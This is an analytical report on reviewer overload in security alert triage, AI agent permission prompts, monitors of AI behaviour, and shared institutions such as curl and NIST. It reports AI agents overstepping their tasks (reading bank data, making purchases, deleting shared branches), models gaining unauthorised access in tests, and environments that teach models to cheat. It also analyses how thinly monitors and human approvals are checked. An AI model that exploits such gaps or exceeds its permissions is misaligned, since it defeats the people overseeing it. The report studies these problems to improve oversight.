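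Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion a review date. The people who would do the reviews added many of the exclusions to save time. At 15 minutes per review, one review of each of the 1,381 exclusions still in place would take them about 345 hours.

### What AI triage has saved

Software can also screen alerts individually. An AI filter typically learns from analysts' past decisions, then discards alerts that look harmless or ranks the most suspicious first. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* surveyed 119 publications, of which 87 were core studies of such tools. Only nine of the 87 used real alert data from security centres or studied tools in use. Another 65 relied mainly on public test data, and 13 on simulations or other limited evidence.

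One of the nine is the study by Yang and colleagues described earlier, which measured alerts without testing a remedy. Four share authors with the survey. The table gives the main results the survey reports for those of the nine that measured a saving.

| Tool and year | Saving | Errors or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE, 2022 | 90.5% less work for analysts | Underestimated the risk in under 0.001% of cases |
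| Filter by Ban and colleagues, 2021 | Wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless alerts | Missed 0.4% of highly critical alerts |
| Filter by Ban and colleagues, 2023 | 53% fewer false positives | None listed |
| Filter by Aminanto and colleagues, 2020 | 31% lower false-positive rate | Scored a random malicious alert above a random harmless one 93% of the time |
| Microsoft Security Copilot, 2023 | Tasks done 26% faster | 7% more accurate |

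DeepCASE saves work by grouping alerts that occur in similar circumstances, so an analyst can judge each group at once. It rarely makes errors, but even a few could matter because successful attacks are also very rare. At the supercomputing centre, about 10 in every 100,000 alerts were connected with a successful attack. If DeepCASE underestimated the risk of one alert in 100,000 there, and that alert always came from an attack, it would underestimate a tenth of the alerts that mattered. Without the single break-in that caused most of those alerts, only about one alert in a million was connected with a successful attack, so the same error rate could mean underestimating all of them. A filter's misses should therefore be reported as a share of real attacks, not of all alerts.

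Analysts helped validate the four filters, according to the survey's criteria. But the results in the table describe how much the filters removed and how accurately they classified alerts. They don't show whether analysts with a shorter queue caught more attacks or examined the remaining alerts more carefully, which a test of congestion would need to measure.

Microsoft's randomised trial of its AI assistant, Security Copilot, had 149 novice analysts complete set tasks, and those with the assistant were faster and more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had it. The assistant helped with each task instead of reducing the number of tasks, so the trial tested whether capacity can grow and can't establish whether it had been congested.

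In the other study, Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts at a working security centre for ten months. The analysts asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, 3,090 questions, or about seven each per month. They most often asked it to explain or write computer commands, and 41% of the conversations were a single exchange. The study did not measure whether investigations became faster or better.

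### Checking what a filter discarded

Analysts never see the alerts that a filter discards by mistake. The survey gives 2% as a typical limit for the share of malicious alerts that a filter in use may discard. In the test by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts recognised 79% of real problems. If a filter discarded 2% of attacks and analysts still recognised 79% of the rest, the team would catch 77% of all attacks. To bring that back up to 79%, analysts would have to recognise 81% of the attacks that reached them.

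That small improvement seems achievable. Analysts would have more time for each alert, and attacks would make up a larger share of the alerts they saw. In the laboratory experiments, people found attacks more easily when attacks were less rare. If the team had previously left most of its queue unread, the gain would be much larger. But a security centre has to measure the filter's errors to know whether the filter has helped.

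Checking a filter by sampling the alerts it discards is slow. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the 13,800 alerts that reached the supercomputing centre's staff each day, or about 12,400. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 discarded alerts comes from an attack, analysts would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find no attacks. The team of nine in the queueing example, which clears 288 alerts a day, would need 104 days to do this, with no other work. The filter could still be discarding about one attack alert a day.

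Planting test attacks is quicker. If the filter passes on all 150 planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it discards fewer than 2% of attacks like those. This is weak evidence of how the filter would handle methods of attack that nobody thought to plant. The team would also have to repeat the test as its network changed, and could not rely on a test done elsewhere. According to the survey, filters trained at one centre consistently work less well at others, yet 79 of its 87 core studies tested a tool in only one environment.

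People who check a discarded alert also need to know why the filter discarded it. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI tools for security centres and found that 88% used methods that do not explain their decisions. Without that explanation, the analyst has to investigate the alert from the beginning, so the filter saves no time on that alert.

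The survey proposes comparing how long an analyst takes without AI to how long the analyst takes with it, including the time to run the tool, verify its answer, switch between tasks and finish any remaining work. For example, if an investigation takes ten minutes by hand, and with AI it takes one minute to run the tool, four to verify the answer, one to switch tasks and two to finish the work, the total is eight minutes and the tool saves two. If verification takes seven minutes instead, the total is eleven and the tool adds a minute.

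A filter trained on tired analysts' decisions can also repeat their mistakes. If analysts dismissed some real attacks because they had too little time, the filter may learn to discard similar ones. Nobody then examines those alerts, so no new decision corrects the error. An exclusion has a similar problem, because it suppresses the alerts that would prompt someone to review the exclusion. A centre could correct some of the filter's errors by sending analysts a random 1% of discarded alerts. At 12,400 discarded alerts a day, that would be 124 alerts, or 43% of what the team of nine can examine.

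## People reviewing the output and warnings of AI systems

AI systems can filter alerts, but they also give people more to review. Some warn people about likely events, such as a hospital patient developing sepsis. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, ask permission before they delete a file or send an email. Monitors, often AI systems themselves, flag another AI system's actions, such as using a password that nobody gave it. If review is delayed, a patient may get sicker and an agent stops work until somebody answers, while a monitor's flag usually concerns something that has already happened.

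### Sepsis warnings

Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At the threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). It missed another 1,709 cases, so it caught 33% of all sepsis cases (its sensitivity).

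Clinicians had already given most of the 843 patients antibiotics promptly. The model flagged only 183 patients whom they had not treated promptly, or about one for every 38 flagged stays. It flagged about 22 stays a day, which a large hospital could probably examine. Staff who ignored these warnings would therefore have had a good reason to do so even when they had time to check them. However, the study did not measure how staff responded, and Epic has since revised the model. The 2026 simulation by Chan and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a hospital's choice of threshold also matters.

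### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

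Neither figure shows fatigue on its own, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reviews every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as a user who approves everything without reading. To detect fatigue, researchers need to know what share of dangerous requests users approve, and whether that share rises as requests accumulate.

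The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The requests users saw also changed, because by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This could mean that they read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, which is a less common reason to reject a single command.

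### Errors as prompts accumulate

Anthropic also measured errors directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired for what it described as a coding study. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Overload is a poor explanation for this decline because the agent waits for each answer, so requests don't pile up. The testers may have stopped noticing what the requests contained, become tired, or learned from 50 harmless requests to expect another. In any of these cases, the earlier requests could have made the dangerous one harder to catch without competing with it for time. This is more like the road wear described at the start than traffic congestion.

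The comparison has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not give the size of the late group. If it had 100 people, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic published the results to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

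Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily reduce errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Time spent on decisions |
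|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Participants with the AI reviewer spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for those who made every decision themselves, but they blocked slightly fewer of the unwanted actions. They may have taken longer only because the AI had left them the harder decisions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to overload anyone, so the study provides little evidence about a developer who faces hundreds.

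Rules did not help much because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison with that group was not fully random.

### More evidence takes more time

A permission request can look harmless because the evidence against it appeared several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

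The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
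| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Organising the facts seemed to help, but after adjustment the change in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4. The difference between the first and last rows is clearer. People in the last row, who had the fullest and best-organised evidence, approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those in the first row and took twice as long.

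Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to the requests the reviewer doesn't reach. Suppose 221 requests arrive in an hour, about 22 of them unsafe. With short descriptions, a reviewer can answer them all at 16.3 seconds each and would approve about 12 of the unsafe ones. With organised evidence, the reviewer would answer 108 requests and approve only two or three unsafe ones. The other 113 requests, about 11 of them unsafe, would go unanswered. If the agents wait for an answer, organised evidence is much safer. If unanswered requests go ahead automatically, about 14 unsafe actions run, slightly more than with short descriptions.

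Real reviewers probably do worse than these error rates suggest, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, and the email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock described earlier found that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Hossain and colleagues gave everyone the same number of requests, so they did not test whether accuracy falls as the number of requests rises.

### Predicting the user's answer

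Software could show users fewer permission prompts by predicting their answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 205 people each answered 20 questions about whether an AI assistant could share particular data with a tool. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need. A model that combined a person's earlier answers with those of similar people correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions, and 94.4% of those it was most confident about.

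The model predicts what people would choose, which may not be what they should choose. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, so an accurate prediction could repeat the mistake without anyone being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. The prediction study can't show how common this is, because everyone answered the same number of questions.

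### Approving an agent's code

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not always review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who closely checked all or most of their agents' code often let some kind of action through with little scrutiny. This was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems. A single survey can't show whether developers' care declined as approval requests increased.

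*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The rise in approvals could explain most of the drop in comments, which the researchers treat as a sign that people inspected the code less. Reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. If approvals had no such comments and other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would have reduced the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole observed drop.

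Approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved, which would have given reviewers good reason to trust the agents more. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The median time from a proposal to its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, as it would if reviewers had a growing backlog, but the data don't show how much of that time they spent on other proposals.

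### Flags about AI behaviour

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that an AI monitor for internal use of Claude Code checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false positives, and a third tool summarised what remained. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

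If each flag came from a separate transcript, the researcher read about one flagged transcript in 500. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of about 62 full-time staff. The report says that neither the monitor nor employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the dangers it considers, such as sabotage of safety research. The transcripts the researcher read are weak evidence of this on their own. If the researcher chose 20 at random each week for a year and found nothing serious, up to about 1,500 of the year's 520,000 flags could still be serious. The summaries should make the researcher's choices much better than random, but the company had tested only the monitor, not the model that removed false positives.

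These figures show that there are far more flags than people can read in full, but not that additional flags make the researcher's judgement worse. In the same report, Anthropic describes employees as not very cautious when they approve commands. It says this is probably because almost none of the commands they check turn out to be malicious. This would be learned discounting, but Anthropic has not tested the explanation.

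By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers train models partly on these environments, which are simulated tasks that reward success, and a flawed one can teach a model to cheat. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and problems arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them.

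In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. An AI developer can pause the work that produces the flags, whereas a hospital can't stop admitting patients until its staff catch up. The company describes congestion but gives no waiting times or staff numbers that would measure it.

Human reviewers had also dismissed some of these flags as false positives even though the environments were flawed. Heavy workloads may have contributed, but the company does not say so. It plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably slow each review.

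Automated searches can also make mistakes. After some models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic had an AI agent search for similar cases, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that turned out to include a fourth incident.

### Designing for a limited reviewer

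Some researchers now think a system must measure its reviewer's capacity and stay within it. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine crew member who operates the combat system and also watches security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices. Their proposed system would use data the submarine already records to estimate how busy the crew is. Tracking more than 15 nearby vessels, for example, would count as a high load.

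The system would handle each alert automatically, show the crew member one step of the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or send the alert to experts on shore. It would show fewer low-value alerts when the crew was busy. It would also estimate how exposed the network was to attack and show more alerts when outside connections were open.

The design could hide a real attack when it would do the most damage, because that is often when the crew is busiest. To limit this risk, the system would keep every hidden alert for later audit and sometimes require a human review even when its scores indicated that none was needed. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts, but nobody has tested this. The Navy could test the hypothesis by planting alerts with known answers in busy and quiet periods of a simulated watch.

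*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of interacting agents could fail. This claim is also an argument, not a measurement. It is plausible because agents can work much faster than people can check them, but how soon oversight saturates depends on how many actions need a human decision.

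### How AI flags differ from bedside alarms

Evidence from hospitals carries over only partly, because AI flags differ from bedside alarms in ways that affect how much attention they need.

| Difference | Effect on congestion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flags can include an explanation | Eases it if the explanation shortens checking, worsens it if reading takes longer | Measured for permission requests |
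| Some flags require reading a long record | Worsens it | Argued |
| The right answer is often disputed or unknown | Worsens it | Argued |
| An agent may wait for permission | Keeps unread requests from running, but encourages users to switch prompts off | Use of bypasses measured, reasons for them mostly argued |

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, without an explanation. An explanation can also mislead if the agent writes it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer does not see the agent's commentary, so the agent can't use it to get a dangerous command approved. A person who relies on the agent's explanation lacks that protection, and checking the explanation against the record takes more time.

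Reviewing an AI system's request can be as quick as checking a bedside alarm. The volunteers in the permission study decided in 16 to 39 seconds, while a nurse may have to walk to another room. Flags about a long task take longer to check because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did and what the user had allowed. Grouping flags from the same task would save time, because one reading could settle several of them.

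Waiting gives users a reason to remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic's August post. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those, and prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. The paper attributes automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. As with the hospital incident reports described earlier, these counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

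Reviewers have a harder time learning from experience when the right answer is disputed. Nurses can often see whether a patient was in trouble, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions. In Yan's study, 88% of participants who decided every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The study counted the call as exceeding the task, but some users would have welcomed it. Anthropic's incident log includes a harder case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If two people review each such flag and a third settles disagreements, each one takes at least twice as much attention.

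## Overload in institutions that many systems report to

Each hospital ward has its own nurses, so even if every ward in a country had too many alarms, an extra alarm on one would not delay anyone on the others. Similarly, if the Anthropic researcher who read about 20 flagged transcripts a week had more to read, reviewers at other companies would not slow down. Evidence about separate teams, however many it covers, therefore can't show that a whole society is short of monitoring capacity.

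Overload can spread between teams in two ways. Many systems may send alerts to the same reviewers, as the two security tools did in the queueing example. Or teams may have separate queues but recruit from the same small group of experts. If one ward hires the only agency nurse available for a night shift, another ward that wanted the same nurse has one fewer person to respond to its alarms.

A software project, a government database, a child-protection hotline and an academic conference all review material from many senders, so they offer a test of whether such institutions become overloaded. The material they receive is more like an escalated case than a raw alert, because a person or company has usually decided to send it.

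### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free program that moves data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone who finds a vulnerability in it, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, can report it to a security team of seven people, whom Stenberg (2026) lists by name.

In April 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, which paid people for genuine vulnerability reports. It paid out over $100,000 for reports that identified 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 people sent in a flood of reports that AI tools had largely made up, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit them.

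The made-up reports soon almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg's *The pressure* puts the rate in spring 2026 at more than one report a day, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the share that the team confirmed. The last column of the table multiplies the rate by this share.

| Period | Reports, compared with 2024 | Share confirmed | Confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 2024 |
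|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | About 15% | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 to 2.5 | Under 5% | Less than 1 |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 | 15% to 16% | 4 to 5 |

Better reports made the overload worse. When a report describes a real vulnerability, the team has to fix the flaw, find out when it first appeared and publish a detailed warning. Suppose this takes ten hours and rejecting a report takes one. If curl received 100 reports in 2024, they would have taken about 235 hours. The larger number in 2025, most of them worthless, would have taken about 325 hours, and the good reports of 2026 about 1,060. Distrust can't explain why the team struggled in 2026, since Stenberg considers the reports mostly accurate and argues that the project can't in good conscience ignore them.

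By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. In the months before, it had received hundreds of reports, and AI had played some part in every one. AI probably caused most of the rise, though some of the people who sent reports would have found the same flaws without it. Many of the reports concern odd combinations of settings that no user is likely to try and that a person would seldom have the patience to search through.

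The team coped by neglecting other work. It put off proposed features and, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss*, refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Urgent reports seem to have fared better. On 15 September, curl received a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. This is a single case from outside the July pause, so it can't establish that serious reports never wait.

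Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts, Stenberg describes this as a way for an exhausted team to survive, and accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. The team's overload therefore puts users at slightly more risk, even if the team never misses a serious report.

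In 2025 the shortage looked limited to curl, because reports to curl rose sharply while those to comparable projects, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed roughly flat. By April 2026, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend as curl. These projects have separate queues, but they draw on some of the same people. Stenberg, for example, also serves on other projects' security teams, so the time he spends on curl reports is unavailable to those teams.

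### The National Vulnerability Database

A confirmed vulnerability usually receives an identifier and enters a public list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies the list into its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add a severity score and the names of the affected products, a process NIST calls enrichment. Organisations use the results to decide which flaws to fix first, and much of their security software reads the entries automatically.

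In February 2024, NIST's contract for analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

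The backlog began with a loss of staff, and growing demand then kept it from shrinking. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but 48,171 arrived that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Better management might have let NIST keep up with submissions in 2025. The inspector general estimated that NIST could have processed about 5,300 entries a month in mid-2024 if all its analysts had been trained and had worked only on enrichment. That is 63,600 a year, well above the number that arrived in 2025. But submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. If that growth rate holds all year, about 64,000 will arrive, and even that team would fall slightly behind.

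The inspector general also checked for delays to urgent entries, looking at 226 vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting and that NIST had not yet analysed. NIST took more than one working day to enrich 34% of them. US federal agencies have two weeks to fix such flaws, so a delay of a few days matters. However, the inspector general chose the one-day standard, and there is no comparable figure from before the backlog. The backlog may have caused the delays, or NIST may always have been late with about a third of such entries.

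Delays at a shared institution also create work elsewhere. If an entry takes half an hour to analyse and 500 organisations each have to do it themselves, they spend a total of 250 hours on work that would have taken NIST half an hour. Those hours come from the same security staff who examine alerts. A delay at a database, unlike one on a busy ward, can therefore slow down teams that have never sent it anything.

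It is unclear how much of the growth is due to AI. NIST's lawyers complained that the inspector general had ignored the spread of AI, which coincided with the backlog. But at curl, accurate AI reports became common only around March 2026, and the made-up reports before then would not have received identifiers. If curl is typical, AI explains little of the growth up to 2025 and perhaps much of the growth since. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, has said AI tools for finding vulnerabilities are largely responsible for a rise in the number of product names that analysts must catalogue.

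On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. It moved older entries from the backlog to a category called "Not Scheduled". This will shrink the official backlog without anyone having analysed those entries, so the backlog's size is no longer a useful measure of congestion.

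### Reports to the CyberTipline

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's staff and software identify the urgent reports and pass them to police in the relevant jurisdiction. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Just over 300 companies sent almost all of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 as urgent, or one in 400.

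Many senders share these reviewers, but the number of reports greatly overstates the reviewers' work because the same images circulate for years. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and once staff have labelled a file, software recognises further copies. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files that year. Its report includes neither staff numbers nor waiting times, so there is no way to tell whether urgent reports waited longer as the number of other reports grew.

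More than 10% of the companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular police force. Unlike a false alarm, such a report may describe real and serious abuse, but the person who receives it can't act on it.

Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and none of these reports contained information that anyone could act on. The other 400,000 or so make up only about 2% of all reports. Much of the growth in other reports is due to a change in the law, which since 2024 has also required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. Reports of enticement rose by 158%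 in 2025 to 1.4 million.

Reports go next to the police, whose queue may be more congested than NCMEC's. About 1.9 million of the 2025 reports concerned individual US states, an average of about 104 a day for each of the 50 states. Software can recognise a copied image in a moment, but a detective has to find out who sent it and whether a child is in danger now. Even if NCMEC processed every report on the day it arrived, investigators could still have more than they can pursue.

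### A conference with a limit per author

STOC is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its reviewers and authors come from the same small field, and few people outside it could judge the papers. The two conferences before STOC 2027 each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400.

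In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

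An author with nine papers usually knows which five are best, but has little reason to hold back the other four unless there is a limit per author. However, the limit affects only prolific authors. If 1,000 people each submit one paper and 50 people each submit ten, a limit of five cuts the total from 1,500 to 1,250. If another 500 people then use AI to write their first paper, the total rises to 1,750 without anyone exceeding the limit. This may be why submissions doubled despite the limit, although they might have risen even further without it.

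These figures show a heavier load, but they don't yet show that reviewing has become worse, or how much of the increase is due to AI. AI has helped settle several major open problems in the field this year, so some of the extra papers may be excellent, but the number of submissions alone can't show how many.

### Ways to ration review

Limits are one of several ways to decide who gets a reviewer's time.

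| Method | What it asks of senders | Who may lose out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Choose their best few | People with many good submissions | STOC 2027 |
| Fee | Pay for each submission | People who can't or won't pay | Considered and rejected at curl |
| Reputation | Protect their record | Newcomers | Bans and public shaming at curl |
| Ranking | Nothing | Anyone whose real problem ranks low | National Vulnerability Database |

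A quota works only if people can't easily get a second identity. Academics submit under their own names, which their careers depend on, but people who report bugs often use pseudonyms. When curl banned reporters for using AI, they could open a new account the next day, according to the Linux news site LWN. The project also required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

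A refundable fee would discourage people who doubt their own reports. Suppose curl charged $50 and returned it for every confirmed vulnerability. Someone with a 5% chance of being right would lose $47.50 on average, and someone with a 90% chance would lose $5. The fee would use what senders know about their own reports, which is the main argument for taxing messages in the economic models described earlier. Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because even people with genuine findings might not bother. STOC's videos require time instead of money, which avoids the payment problems but could still deter people with genuine findings.

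Reputation is hard to use when most senders are new, and Stenberg notes that most of curl's reports come from people reporting to the project for the first time. Even an established sender's record may be a poor guide to the next report. Anthropic's automated scanner found the serious flaw that curl corrected in October. In November the same scanner produced a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all minor, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. If the October find had led the team to trust the scanner, they would have hurried through a batch with nothing urgent in it. They might then be slow with the next serious flaw if the November batch made them distrust it.

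Ranking doesn't need the senders' cooperation, so they can't evade it by changing names. It works well if reviewers can recognise a serious case quickly. The curl team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were not of high severity. NIST has a harder task, because a flaw in an obscure product may be critical to the few organisations that use it. NIST lets users request enrichment by email. This helps users who already know that a neglected entry matters, but others may need the enrichment to find that out.

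NCMEC has also used a fifth approach, telling senders what is wrong with their reports. It notifies companies whose reports consistently lack useful information, and it published a list of 12 companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports did not show where the offence occurred. Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI were on the list, and NCMEC says their reporting improved significantly in early 2026. This approach can work where a few large senders account for most of the volume, but it would be much less practical at curl, where each stranger may send only one report.

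### Can capacity grow?

Expanding the capacity for shared review could reduce congestion, and NIST's record year shows that output can rise quickly. Much of NIST's remaining work also looks avoidable. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another US agency, duplicated each other's enrichment work at least 21,000 times between May 2024 and December 2025. Nearly 80% of the organisations that submit vulnerabilities already supply a severity score, yet NIST long calculated its own.

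More money would also help, and Stenberg wants more of the companies that use curl to pay for support so that the project can employ more developers. AI can do some of the reviewers' work. Reports to curl now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be difficult to produce. AI assistants also saved some time in the tests in security centres described earlier.

The increase in reports may also be temporary. If AI is working through a backlog of old bugs, reports should fall once maintainers have fixed them. A commenter from the HAProxy project, replying to Stenberg, said that some of the bugs now reported to the project are more than ten years old, and expects fewer reports in future. But developers keep adding new bugs, and fixes attract attention. When curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, many people use AI models to search for similar ones. If every ten reports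 handled led to three more, and those led to others at the same rate, an initial 100 would become about 143. Handling reports faster would then bring the extra ones sooner, much as a new lane attracts traffic.

Training new staff takes time, including the time of people who already know the work. NIST signed its new contract in May 2024 and did not have a fully trained team until November. Suppose a new curl developer contributes nothing for six months while taking up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, then does a full share. The team gets less done during those six months and breaks even only after seven and a half. Reports to curl roughly doubled between 2025 and spring 2026, so a team that hired enough people for the 2025 load would still have been behind.

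Hiring also doesn't add to society's capacity if it only moves experts between institutions. NIST and CISA used the same contractor for enrichment. In December 2024 CISA stopped identifying affected products, partly because this was the slowest part of the work. That reduced CISA's workload but left NIST as the only government source of this information. Training more people or automating the task would increase total capacity.

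AI reviewers don't tire and can work in parallel, but they may make the same mistakes as one another. Let m be the share of serious problems that each of two reviewers misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

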